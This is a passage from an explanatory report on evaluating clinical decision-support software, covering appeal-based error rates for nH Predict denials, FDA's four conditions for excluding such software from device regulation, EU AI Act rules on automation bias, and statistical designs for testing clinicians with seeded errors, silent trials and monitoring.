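If coverage regularly ends on the projected day, the tool will also seem more accurate than it is. Mrs F's record will show a predicted stay of 17 days and an actual stay of 17 days, even if she could not yet climb her own stairs. If developers later add her record to the database, the next patient like her will get a similar estimate.

### Why reversed denials don't give an error rate

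According to the complaint, about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. News reports often give the 90% figure as nH Predict's error rate, although it covers only appealed denials.

Out of 100,000 denials, those figures would give 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody reviewed the other 99,800 denials, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unreviewed denial was right, to 99.98%, if every one was wrong. The reversal rate can't narrow this range unless the appealed cases resemble the rest.

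Appealed denials probably aren't representative of all denials. Patients are more likely to appeal when their case is strong and when a relative or doctor can help them, but some of those with the best grounds may be too ill or confused to do it. An appeal may also succeed because the facility sends in notes that the first reviewer never received. In that case, the denial was wrong for the patient, but the reviewer may have judged the available evidence correctly.

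The table applies the same calculation to two other sets of denials. The figures for all Medicare Advantage requests come from HEALTH CARE un-covered. Those for nursing facilities come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). The last column gives the possible share of wrong denials, assuming that every reversal corrected a mistake.

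| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged in the complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% to 99.98% |
| All advance requests, 2023 | 12% | Over 80% | About 10% to 98% |
| Admission to nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |

The bottom row is the most informative, since insurers reversed at least 17% of all those denials. That is a serious failure rate even if every unappealed denial was correct. But it doesn't measure nH Predict's performance. UnitedHealth says coordinators had stopped using the tool for admission reviews a year earlier, yet insurers still reversed 97% of naviHealth's appealed denials. If so, a reversal rate that high can occur without the algorithm, and the 90% rate in the complaint isn't evidence that the algorithm was at fault.

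An error rate for denials would also be a poor measure of errors in the predicted number of days. A physician may rightly end coverage on day 12 for a patient whom the tool expected to stay 17 days. Independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed, to find out how often denials are wrong. To measure the tool's errors, they would have to judge when each patient was ready to leave, without seeing the tool's estimate or the date payment stopped.

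### Predictions for the hospital team

Hospitals can use similar predictions before a patient leaves. A discharge-readiness score estimates whether a patient will be fit to go home soon, and a readmission score estimates the risk that they will return. Here the treating team receives the prediction, and it can use a readiness score to book transport and home care in advance or to send the patient home earlier. Both responses shorten the stay, but sending the patient home earlier carries more risk.

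Evaluators therefore have to consider length of stay and readmissions together. Suppose a hospital introduces a readiness score and the average stay of its next 1,000 patients falls from 6 days to 5.5, which saves 500 bed-days. If readmissions rise from 10% to 13%, 30 more patients return and, at six days each, use 180 of those bed-days. The hospital still saves 320 bed-days, so the score would appear successful if evaluators looked only at bed use.

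A readmission score can have the opposite problem. If it flags a patient and a nurse's home visit then prevents the readmission, the flag looks like a false alarm in the hospital's data, so a useful score may appear inaccurate. To separate prevented readmissions from false alarms, a hospital could hide the score for a random group of patients, as the Vimercate trial did with its reminders, and compare how many in each group were readmitted.

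## What regulators require about the clinician's part

In the United States, software that advises clinicians can be exempt from medical-device regulation if the clinicians can check its advice. Congress created this exclusion from the definition of a device in 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets the exclusion in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Developers don't need FDA's permission to sell excluded software, and they usually decide for themselves whether their software qualifies for the exclusion.

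### The four conditions

Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four conditions in the statute.

| Condition | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or monitor | Matching a recorded diagnosis to a guideline | Marking suspicious areas on a mammogram |
| 2. It displays or analyses medical information | Using a single blood glucose result | Using the stream of readings from a glucose monitor |
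| 3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional | Listing treatment options in order of priority | Giving a directive, or advising patients directly |
| 4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it | Showing the guideline and how the patient matches it | Hiding which facts influenced the recommendation |

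Under the first condition, tools that mark mammograms and colonoscopy video are devices. FDA also lists sepsis alarms as devices because they give a specific warning and support an urgent decision. But software that helps assemble discharge papers can meet all four conditions, as can drug-allergy and drug-interaction warnings. Some of the alerts that doctors override most often can therefore reach them without FDA review.

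For the fourth condition, FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software, which patients it is for, and what information it needs. Developers should describe in plain language how they built and tested it, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies. The software should show the patient information relevant to the recommendation and flag missing or unexpected values.

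This last item could prevent some errors. If Mr D's overdose warning had displayed his recorded weight of 7 kilograms, the typing error would have been easy to spot. But software can't display a fact that nobody recorded, such as Ms C's long flight.

### Single recommendations

On 6 January 2026, FDA replaced its 2022 guidance with the current version. In the 2022 guidance, the agency interpreted the third condition as requiring a list of options. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that developers seemed to need a list even when only one option made clinical sense.

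FDA still holds that software giving one specific recommendation fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency now says it will not enforce the device requirements, a policy called enforcement discretion. The software is still legally a device, and FDA could resume enforcement without a change in the law. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) is therefore not quite right in describing such software as falling outside the definition of a device.

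The policy covers software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. It also covers software that drafts the summary of a radiology report, including a specific diagnosis, but only if the software works from the radiologist's findings and does not analyse the image.

As Covington notes, FDA does not explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. One of the agency's examples allows software to show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The software has to estimate how probable they are, and it may be wrong. A chatbot that underestimated the chance of a clot in Ms C's lung could present pneumonia as the only diagnosis, and her doctor would have no reminder to consider a clot.

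A list doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best sepsis treatment more often than those who received less prescriptive advice.

### Time-critical decisions

The 2022 guidance also used the third condition to exclude software for time-critical decisions. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*, FDA reasoned that software was more likely to replace the professional's judgment the more automated it was and the more urgent the decision. FDA has now moved urgency to the fourth condition, on the grounds that a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed in a March webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that FDA still considers urgency.

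Covington considers the overall approach unchanged, since software must meet all four conditions anyway. But the move does affect urgent single recommendations, which now fail the fourth condition as well as the third. They remain fully regulated because enforcement discretion covers only software that meets every condition except the third.

The guidance does not define "time-critical". FDA would regulate a tool that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, but would not enforce the rules for one that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. Developers of tools that predict events over the next few days cannot tell from the guidance whether FDA would regulate them.

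### Changes since January

FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January to delete a leftover reference to time-critical decisions from the discussion of the third condition. On 7 January, it had also withdrawn its separate guidance on clinical evaluation of software devices, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

Neither version of the decision-support guidance explains how a chatbot used by clinicians could meet the conditions. The current version mentions AI and machine learning only as examples of methods that a developer might summarise for users. In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which writes text or creates images. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal. The FDA paper outlines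 a "competency assessment" modelled on physician training, with benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation.

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 on its own scored much higher than doctors who could use it. Benchmarks alone would not detect such a gap, so the clinical stage would have to test clinicians together with the model. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

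### Two tools for patients on blood thinners

Two invented tools show how the conditions work. The first, a clinic tool, helps doctors choose a blood thinner for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. It ranks three drugs using the patient's diagnosis, age, kidney test result and current medicines. It shows the relevant part of the guideline beside each drug and warns the doctor if the kidney test result is missing.

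The ward tool uses similar information about hospital patients who already take a blood thinner. It estimates each patient's risk of serious bleeding in the next 12 hours. When the risk crosses a threshold, it pages the doctor with an instruction to give the antidote.

| Condition | Clinic tool | Ward tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Meets it | Meets it, unless it analyses readings from a bedside monitor |
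| 2. Medical information | Meets it | Meets it, with the same exception |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Meets it with a ranked list | Fails, because it gives a directive |
| 4. Independent review | Meets it, if the explanation is adequate | Fails, because the decision is urgent |
| Result | Not a device | Device |

In FDA's examples, a ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation meets the third condition, while software that detects poisoning by the heart drug digoxin and recommends the antidote is a device.

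Small changes could turn the clinic tool into a device. It would fail the first condition if it measured the heart rhythm from an electrical trace, the third if it gave its ranking to patients, and the fourth if it ranked the drugs using clinical studies but did not let the doctor read the full reports. FDA concludes that a similar tool for depression fails the fourth condition for the same reason.

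The clinic tool can also do serious harm, because a patient may have a stroke or a bleed months later if it ranks the wrong drug first. The four conditions don't depend on how severe the harm from wrong advice could be, so severity matters mainly through two exceptions in the law. The exclusion does not apply to software that meets the criteria for the highest-risk class of device, and the health secretary can bring software back under regulation if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse consequences.

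### Being able to check and actually checking

The fourth condition depends on what the developer intends the software to do. A developer can satisfy it by giving clinicians enough information to check a recommendation, even if they never read that information. FDA says only that developers "may need" to do usability testing in some cases. Such a test could show that clinicians understand the information when asked to read it, without showing that they read it at work.

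Clinicians often don't read the explanations for an AI's recommendations. In the British antibiotic experiment, they opened the explanations in only 9% of the cases where they could, and when image readers did see explanations, these often failed to prevent errors. Suppose clinicians catch 80% of wrong recommendations when they read the explanation and 30% when they don't. If they read it 9% of the time, they catch about 35% overall. If the explanation were so good that they caught every error when they read it, the overall rate would rise only to about 36%. If they instead read the original explanation twice as often, it would rise to 39%. These catch rates are invented, but they illustrate why a regulator that examines only the explanation could miss most of the problem.

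In its guidance, FDA recognises automation bias, describes both commission and omission errors, and states that urgency makes the bias worse because people have too little time to consider other information. Cooley objects that the agency supports its concern with a single paper from 2004, before smartphones were common. The paper's age is a weak objection because more recent experiments have also found that wrong advice misleads doctors.

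A stronger objection is that people also follow wrong advice when they have time to check it. The doctors in Pakistan had about 12 minutes for each case and still scored lower with wrong recommendations than with correct ones. A countdown did not make the pathology specialists abandon right answers more often. Goddard and colleagues did find that time pressure affects reliance, so FDA has some reason to treat urgent tools more strictly, but it can't assume clinicians will check recommendations from other tools.

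Time pressure depends as much on the clinician's working day as on the decision. Choosing a long-term blood thinner isn't urgent for the patient, but the doctor may have ten minutes for the whole appointment. A developer could test whether doctors review the basis for a recommendation under those conditions by giving them some wrong recommendations and counting how many they catch.

### The case for a lighter rule

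Critics argued that FDA's 2022 guidance added requirements that Congress never wrote. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy made this objection in 2024. The statute does not mention time-critical decisions or clearly require a list of options.

Stricter regulation can also harm patients by delaying useful tools. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, correct alerts helped students catch dangerous drugs far more often. If regulation kept such software out of a hospital for a year, nobody would count the errors it could have prevented. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that poorly calibrated rules could delay access to beneficial tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers and software developers, which have a financial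 interest in lighter rules, but its argument about delay does not depend on that interest.

Regulation could also slow repairs. If developers had to document and test every change to an alert rule as a change to a medical device, they might leave bad alerts in place for longer.

These arguments are convincing for software that compares a patient with a published guideline, because a doctor can check the match quickly and an ordinary reference book offers similar advice with no FDA review. They are weaker for a chatbot's diagnosis, which is much harder to check. FDA could keep the exclusion for both and still expect chatbot developers to show that doctors catch wrong advice.

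### What device makers have to show about users

The maker of the ward tool would have to follow design controls, a documented process for turning users' needs into a finished product and testing the result. Since February 2026, FDA's quality rules for devices have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. The standard requires makers to define usability and safety requirements as well as technical ones, verify that the design meets them, and validate that the product suits its intended use.

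For the ward tool, verification might show that the page reaches the doctor within a minute of the risk crossing the threshold. Validation would have to show that the product works for the doctors who receive the page.

A second standard, IEC 62366-1, describes how to study those doctors. FDA recognises it, so makers can cite it as evidence, but they may use another method. The maker first describes the users and the places where they work. It then identifies mistakes in using the product that could cause harm, such as giving the antidote to the wrong patient because two names look alike on the pager. It tests early designs with users, revises them, and then tests the finished interface on the tasks where a mistake could do the most harm. FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users for this last test.

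This process is much more demanding than the fourth condition because the maker has to watch people use the product. But it focuses on mistakes in using the interface. IEC 62366-1 defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result other than the one the maker intended or the user expected. If the ward tool sends a false alarm and the doctor gives the antidote, the doctor has used the interface as the maker designed it. The maker could classify this as a fault in the prediction and never test whether doctors would catch it.

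A careful maker would include false alarms and missed bleeds in its risk analysis and in the final test. Neither standard explicitly requires testing users with wrong advice, so whether this happens depends largely on the maker and on what FDA's reviewers ask for. A test with 15 doctors can also miss a common problem. If one doctor in ten would obey a particular false alarm, there is about a 21% chance that none of the 15 would.

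### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design those the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must also enable those people to interpret the output correctly, to disregard or override it, and to remain aware that they may tend to rely on it too much, which the Act explicitly calls automation bias.

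An American developer can keep its software outside device regulation by making the advice reviewable, while a European provider of a high-risk system must make human oversight possible and still meet all the Act's other requirements. The clinic tool would probably face regulation in Europe, because EU law generally treats software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

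Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. Explaining the errors beforehand only partly protected the students in the cockpit experiments, and the doctors in Pakistan did worse with wrong advice despite their training. A provider could display a warning about over-reliance and claim to have raised awareness, but because oversight must be effective, a regulator would have grounds to ask for more.

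Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for reducing the bias unevenly between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. A provider can decide when and how the advice appears on screen. But a hospital decides how many patients each doctor sees and whether a senior colleague is available, and these can affect how much doctors rely on the advice as much as the design does.

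None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in its 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include triage of emergency patients. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. That annex included the medical-device law when the Act was adopted in 2024, so the later date should apply to most diagnostic and treatment software.

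### Disclosures inside the health record

A separate American rule covers electronic health records, where clinicians see much of their decision support. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies these record systems. According to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*, certified products support care at more than 96% of hospitals.

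An ONC rule finalised in 2023 requires developers to give users information about the decision-support tools they supply with certified records. According to Healthcare Dive, this information covers how to use the tool, its known risks and inappropriate uses, and how the developer maintains and updates it. For predictive models, people often call this information a "model card". The developer must also have a process for managing the risks of those models.

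These requirements are about to end. ONC proposed removing them in December 2025 and published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October 2026. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). It removes the disclosure requirements for both predictive models and rule-based tools, and the risk-management requirement for predictive models. ONC dropped many of its other plans, cutting 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed.

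ONC justified the proposed removal partly by a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. That reason is plausible for a doctor in the middle of an appointment, who is even less likely to open a model card than an on-screen explanation of the recommendation. But the people who choose and monitor a hospital's software can also use the information. From a list of inputs, they would have learned, for example, that Epic's first sepsis model used doctors' antibiotic orders.

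Hospitals can still demand this information when they buy software, though small hospitals have less bargaining power. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) notes that developers of predictive tools may still have obligations under customer contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination law. Developers who want to stay outside device regulation also have a reason to keep publishing much of this information, because FDA recommends it to meet the fourth condition. But FDA does not review those products before sale, so a hospital that wants to know whether the information is accurate has to check it itself.

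## How to test the clinician and the tool together

To find out whether clinicians practice more safely with a tool, a hospital or developer can run the tests in this table, roughly in the order listed.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Which errors could injure a patient, and what the design must do about them | How often those errors happen |
| Simulated use with seeded errors | How often clinicians accept wrong advice and reject right advice | How they behave after months of ordinary work |
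| Silent trial | How often the tool is right about the hospital's own patients | What clinicians do with its advice |
| Staged release | Whether care improves on the first wards to use the tool | Rare harms |
| Monitoring | Whether the tool or its users get worse over time | What would have happened without the tool |

Few products seem to go through all of them. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Three is very few, even though the search may have missed studies that don't name the product, and some devices, such as software that sharpens a scan, hardly need a trial that counts deaths.

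### Hazards of a sepsis dosing model

A hazard analysis lists the ways a tool could contribute to an injury and sets a written safety requirement for each. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, did this for the AI Clinician, the sepsis dosing model from the vignette experiment with intensive-care doctors. The model uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns from past records which doses lead to the most reward. Its developers set the reward as positive if a patient is alive after 90 days and negative if not. That reward does not rule out a dose that most doctors would call dangerous.

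The team used a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which links each hazard on the ward to a requirement for the model. They drew on the literature and expert opinion to define four hazards: too little fluid, too much fluid, too little vasopressor and too much vasopressor. They then examined 984,269 points in intensive-care records and counted how often each dangerous situation arose and how often the doctors gave the hazardous treatment.

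| Patient's condition | Hazardous treatment | Times the condition arose | Doctors gave the hazardous treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and almost no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 3% |
| Low blood pressure and probably too little fluid in the circulation | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure and already overloaded with fluid | Maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

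Not all of these treatments were mistakes. Some patients were probably dying, and their doctors had stopped trying to raise their blood pressure. After certain brain haemorrhages, doctors deliberately keep blood pressure high. The records don't include these reasons, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that they could not remove all of these patients from the data.

The team then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, which they found by trial and error. Doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original model recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929. The team stresses the 12% reduction compared with doctors, but the original model had already achieved more than half of it. Adding the penalty removed 1,150 of the original model's hazardous recommendations, or about 6%.

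That leaves nearly 19,000. A penalty makes the model less likely to recommend a hazardous dose but does not forbid it. Nagendran and colleagues also describe how the original AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a dose for each group. If the retrained model does the same, the dose for some groups is probably hazardous for some patients and fine for others.

A simple rule could block every remaining case, because each hazard is defined by a few measurements and a dose, which ordinary software can compare. But the rule would also block the right advice for the patient with the brain haemorrhage, and the doctor would need to know why no advice appeared. The paper also names hazards beyond these four that a finished product would have to cover, such as giving a large amount of fluid to a patient with heart failure.

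### Requirements for the doctor's part

The 2022 analysis used old records, so no doctor saw the recommendations. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* points out that methods such as AMLAS help make the model itself safe but do not fully address how clinicians interact with it. It describes an alternative that starts from the whole clinical system. In a Hazard and Operability Analysis, for example, a team asks at each step of a process what would happen if something were missing, late, too high or too low.

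*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol, applies this wider view to an ambulance service. Its investigators planned to turn the hazards into requirements for both the model and the screen, then measure in simulation how long staff took to recognise a problem and act on it. For a sepsis dosing tool, the requirements might include the following invented examples.

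| What goes wrong | What the doctor may do | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The tool recommends a dangerous dose | Accept it | Doctors accept fewer than 5% of dangerous doses |
| The blood pressure is missing, so the tool gives no advice | Assume that the current dose is fine | The screen gives the reason, and doctors set the dose themselves |
| The advice uses an old blood pressure reading | Give a dose that no longer fits | The advice disappears once the reading is 15 minutes old |
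| The advice is right but unusual | Reject it | Doctors reject no more than 20% of right advice |

Testers can check the 15-minute limit without doctors, but not the limits of 5% and 20%.

### Designing a test with seeded errors

The core of the test compares clinicians randomly assigned to work with or without the tool, with the same patients in both groups. The group without the tool provides the baseline that several of the earlier experiments lacked. In the intensive-care simulation, Festor and colleagues used each doctor's own first dose as the baseline. That is efficient, but choosing a dose before seeing the AI's recommendation may protect doctors from bad advice.

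The workload in the test should resemble that of a real shift. Doctors in the simulation spent about seven minutes on each patient, with no time limit, and made one decision before moving on. A harder test would give them several patients at once, interrupt them with phone calls, and let the patients' condition change between decisions. The test should also give participants the same information about the tool that they would get at work. Festor and colleagues told doctors that the AI had performed well on past records but that nobody had tested it on new patients, which may have made them more careful than a sales presentation would have.

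Errors should also be rare, though this makes the test take longer. A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, so an attentive doctor might have begun to expect them. If only 2% are wrong, a doctor has to work through 50 cases to see one error. Sixty doctors would then handle 3,000 cases to produce 60 responses to wrong advice. That takes 350 hours at seven minutes a case, or 50 hours for a one-minute task such as approving a prescription. A team that doesn't have this much time can include errors more often, but should treat the result as a best case.

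The errors used in the test should include missing and wrong advice, moderate and extreme mistakes, and both invented mistakes and ones the tool actually makes.

Testing with simulated clinicians costs much less than testing with real ones. For *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) built a test bed in which computer-generated psychologists accept, change or defer an AI's mental-health diagnoses. They ran 480,000 simulations based on 276 interviews and report that adding a confirmation step raised acceptance by 23%. But the program sets the odds of each response in advance. Under one of its rules, a simulated psychologist who makes an unlikely override accepts the AI's diagnosis instead, so adding friction, such as a confirmation step, raises acceptance by design. Such a test bed can't predict what real clinicians will do, but it can reveal broken buttons and faulty logs before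 anyone recruits clinicians.

### How many wrong recommendations to show

Suppose doctors must accept fewer than 5% of dangerous recommendations, and in a test with 60 of them they accept none. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no acceptances would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 4.6%. A rate of 5% or more is therefore hard to reconcile with the result. The exact limit, with 95% confidence, is:

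upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Here n is the number of independent trials, none of which ended in an acceptance. For 60 trials, the bound is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, so a team that wants to rule out a rate of 1% needs about 300 trials.

A test that allows no acceptances of dangerous recommendations will also fail many good tools. If doctors' true acceptance rate is 1%, there is a 45% chance that they will accept at least one of 60 dangerous recommendations. A larger test can allow one or two acceptances and still rule out a rate of 5%.

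| Dangerous recommendations shown | Acceptances allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 5% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 5% | 87% |

The team has to choose a row before the test starts. Suppose it plans 60 trials, sees one acceptance and then adds 33 more trials in the hope of passing under the second row. A tool with a true acceptance rate of 5% then has two opportunities to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from about 5% to about 7%. Dropping awkward cases or redefining "dangerous" after the test would distort the result more and be harder to detect.

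A 5% limit is strict, given that doctors in the intensive-care simulation would have let 17% of the unsafe doses go ahead even though those doses were extreme. Such a limit makes sense for errors that could kill. For milder ones, it is more useful to require that clinicians with the tool make no more serious errors overall than those without it. That comparison needs more data. A team needs about 200 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 10% to 20%.

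The team also needs a limit for rejected right advice. Otherwise doctors could pass the test by rejecting everything.

### Several decisions by the same clinician

If six doctors each see ten wrong recommendations, the 60 trials are not independent, because a doctor who accepts one wrong recommendation is probably more likely to accept others. Suppose one doctor in ten accepts every wrong recommendation and the rest accept none, so the overall rate is 10%, twice the limit. There is a 53% chance that a group of six includes no doctor who accepts wrong recommendations, and the tool would then pass with no acceptances in 60 trials. If 60 doctors each saw one wrong recommendation, the chance of no acceptances would be 0.2%.

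Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent trials the data are worth:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of wrong recommendations each doctor sees, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between one doctor's decisions. ρ is 0 if a doctor's first response doesn't help predict the next, and 1 if each doctor always responds the same way. The table assumes that ρ is 0.3 and that there were no acceptances in 60 trials.

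| Doctors | Wrong recommendations each | Effective number of trials | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 3 | 38 | 7.7% |
| 6 | 10 | 16 | 17% |

If no clinician accepts any unsafe advice, the results can't be used to estimate ρ, the correlation between decisions by the same clinician. The team therefore has to assume a value beforehand, preferably from an earlier experiment. With two unsafe cases per doctor, as in the intensive-care simulation, correcting for this correlation makes little difference. Festor and colleagues calculated their 95% interval for stopping unsafe advice, 75% to 91%, as if all 76 decisions were independent. With a correlation of 0.3, it would be about 73% to 93%.

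Repeating the same case causes a similar problem. If sixty doctors all reject one absurd dose, that provides little evidence about how they would respond to other errors, just as two photographs provided little evidence about pharmacists. A good test therefore includes a range of people and a range of errors.

### Running the tool silently

After the simulation, the hospital can run a silent trial, hiding the tool's advice from clinicians and later comparing it with what happened to the patients. Because the advice is hidden, it can't change the outcomes used to judge it, as visible sepsis alerts can. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* treats silent trials as a separate way of deploying AI, with its own kind of evidence.

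A silent trial also exposes faults that tests on stored data can miss. For example, blood results may reach the software an hour late, or a ward may record weights in a field that the software doesn't read. The hospital can also count how many alerts each nurse would have received on a night shift, and change the threshold before staff learn to ignore the alerts.

The trial has to last long enough to include enough cases of the condition. If 30 patients a month develop sepsis and the tool catches about 80% of them, the trial needs about 246 cases, or about eight months, to estimate that share to within five percentage points. A hospital with five cases a month would need about four years and would do better to pool its results with other hospitals.

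Before a silent trial starts, the hospital must decide what to do if the hidden output suggests that a patient is in danger. In Penda's 2025 study, a patient in the comparison group died after hidden red alerts. Having someone check the most urgent alerts could save a life, though the trial would no longer be fully silent.

The errors found are good test cases for another round of simulation because they are real mistakes the tool made on the hospital's own patients. The simulation can show how many of these errors clinicians would catch.

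### Releasing the tool in stages

The hospital can then show the advice to a few clinicians and review every serious case before extending it to more wards. If it randomizes the order in which wards get the tool, as the Saudi sepsis trial did, it can compare wards with and without the tool in the same month. Comparing the same ward before and after it gets the tool would mix the tool's effect with that of a flu season or a new head nurse.

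Each stage needs rules, written in advance, for when to continue and when to stop. For example, the hospital might pause if clinicians follow two dangerous recommendations in a month, or if the time from a blood result to treatment gets longer. Without such rules, managers who have paid for the software will be tempted to explain away each incident.

The early stages of a rollout reveal only common problems. If 300 patients pass through the first wards without a serious injury from the tool, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. After 3,000 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.1%, or 50 injuries a year in a hospital group that uses the tool for 50,000 patients a year.

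### Monitoring, and why override counts need case review

A tool can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* attributes this to changes in patients, clinical practice, devices and coding systems. It recommends that hospitals track measures including accuracy, missing values, performance in different groups of patients and the override rate. But the override rate can stay level while care gets worse. In this invented example, a tool gives 1,000 recommendations a month.

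| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 890 | 840 |
| Right advice overridden | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 | 60 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |

The tool now makes twice as many mistakes, and clinicians catch the same number as before. Six times as many patients get the wrong treatment, but the override rate would not change. A rising override rate is also hard to interpret, because the tool may have become worse, clinicians may have become better at spotting its errors, or they may have started overriding its recommendations without reading them.

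Someone has to review the cases, including those in which the clinician accepted the advice. If reviewers checked a random 100 of the 900 accepted recommendations each month, they would find about one error in January and about seven in June. If they reviewed only the overrides, they would find the same 40 errors in both months. Reviewers should assess each patient before they see the advice or the clinician's response, since either could sway them.

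*Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating AI-written notes, suggests a similar check for clinicians who use software to draft notes from conversations. For about one visit in 20, the clinician writes or dictates their own brief note before reading the draft. Comparing the two can reveal omissions. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would write about one extra note a day, which is manageable, but the check would take a long time to reveal a problem that affects one note in 500.

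Hospitals may be doing little of this. In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) reports that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found that none described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight, although nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing. Yesil does not identify the review, so readers can't easily check the claim. The title also overstates the finding, because a study may omit an oversight arrangement that exists. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample, finding none would be compatible with up to about 22% of such studies describing one.

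### Effects that change with use

Clinicians may use a tool differently on the hundredth patient than on the first. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that assist people, 149 of them in medicine. Only 51 of the 274 (18.6%) dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm.

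They propose measuring four effects. Suppose four groups of clinicians make decisions about similar patients in the same month, with these shares of correct decisions.

| Symbol | Experience with the tool | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| N | Never had it | 70% |
| F | Using it for the first time | 82% |
| A | Have always had it | 76% |
| W | Had it until now, but it has just been withdrawn | 66% |

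- **Immediate effect** = F − N = 82 − 70 = +12 points. This is what the tool does for someone new to it.
- **Habituation effect** = A − F = 76 − 82 = −6 points. This is the change that comes from having used it before.
- **Global effect** = A − N = 76 − 70 = +6 points. This is the difference between having the tool throughout and never having it.
- **Skilling effect** = W − N = 66 − 70 = −4 points. A negative value means deskilling, and a positive one means that clinicians have learned from the tool.

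The global effect always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, because F cancels out: (F − N) + (A − F) = A − N. Here, 12 − 6 = 6. A trial that compared only clinicians who always had the tool with clinicians who never had it would correctly measure a gain of six points. It would not show that half of the initial benefit had been lost, or that clinicians used to the tool did worse than the others whenever the software was down.

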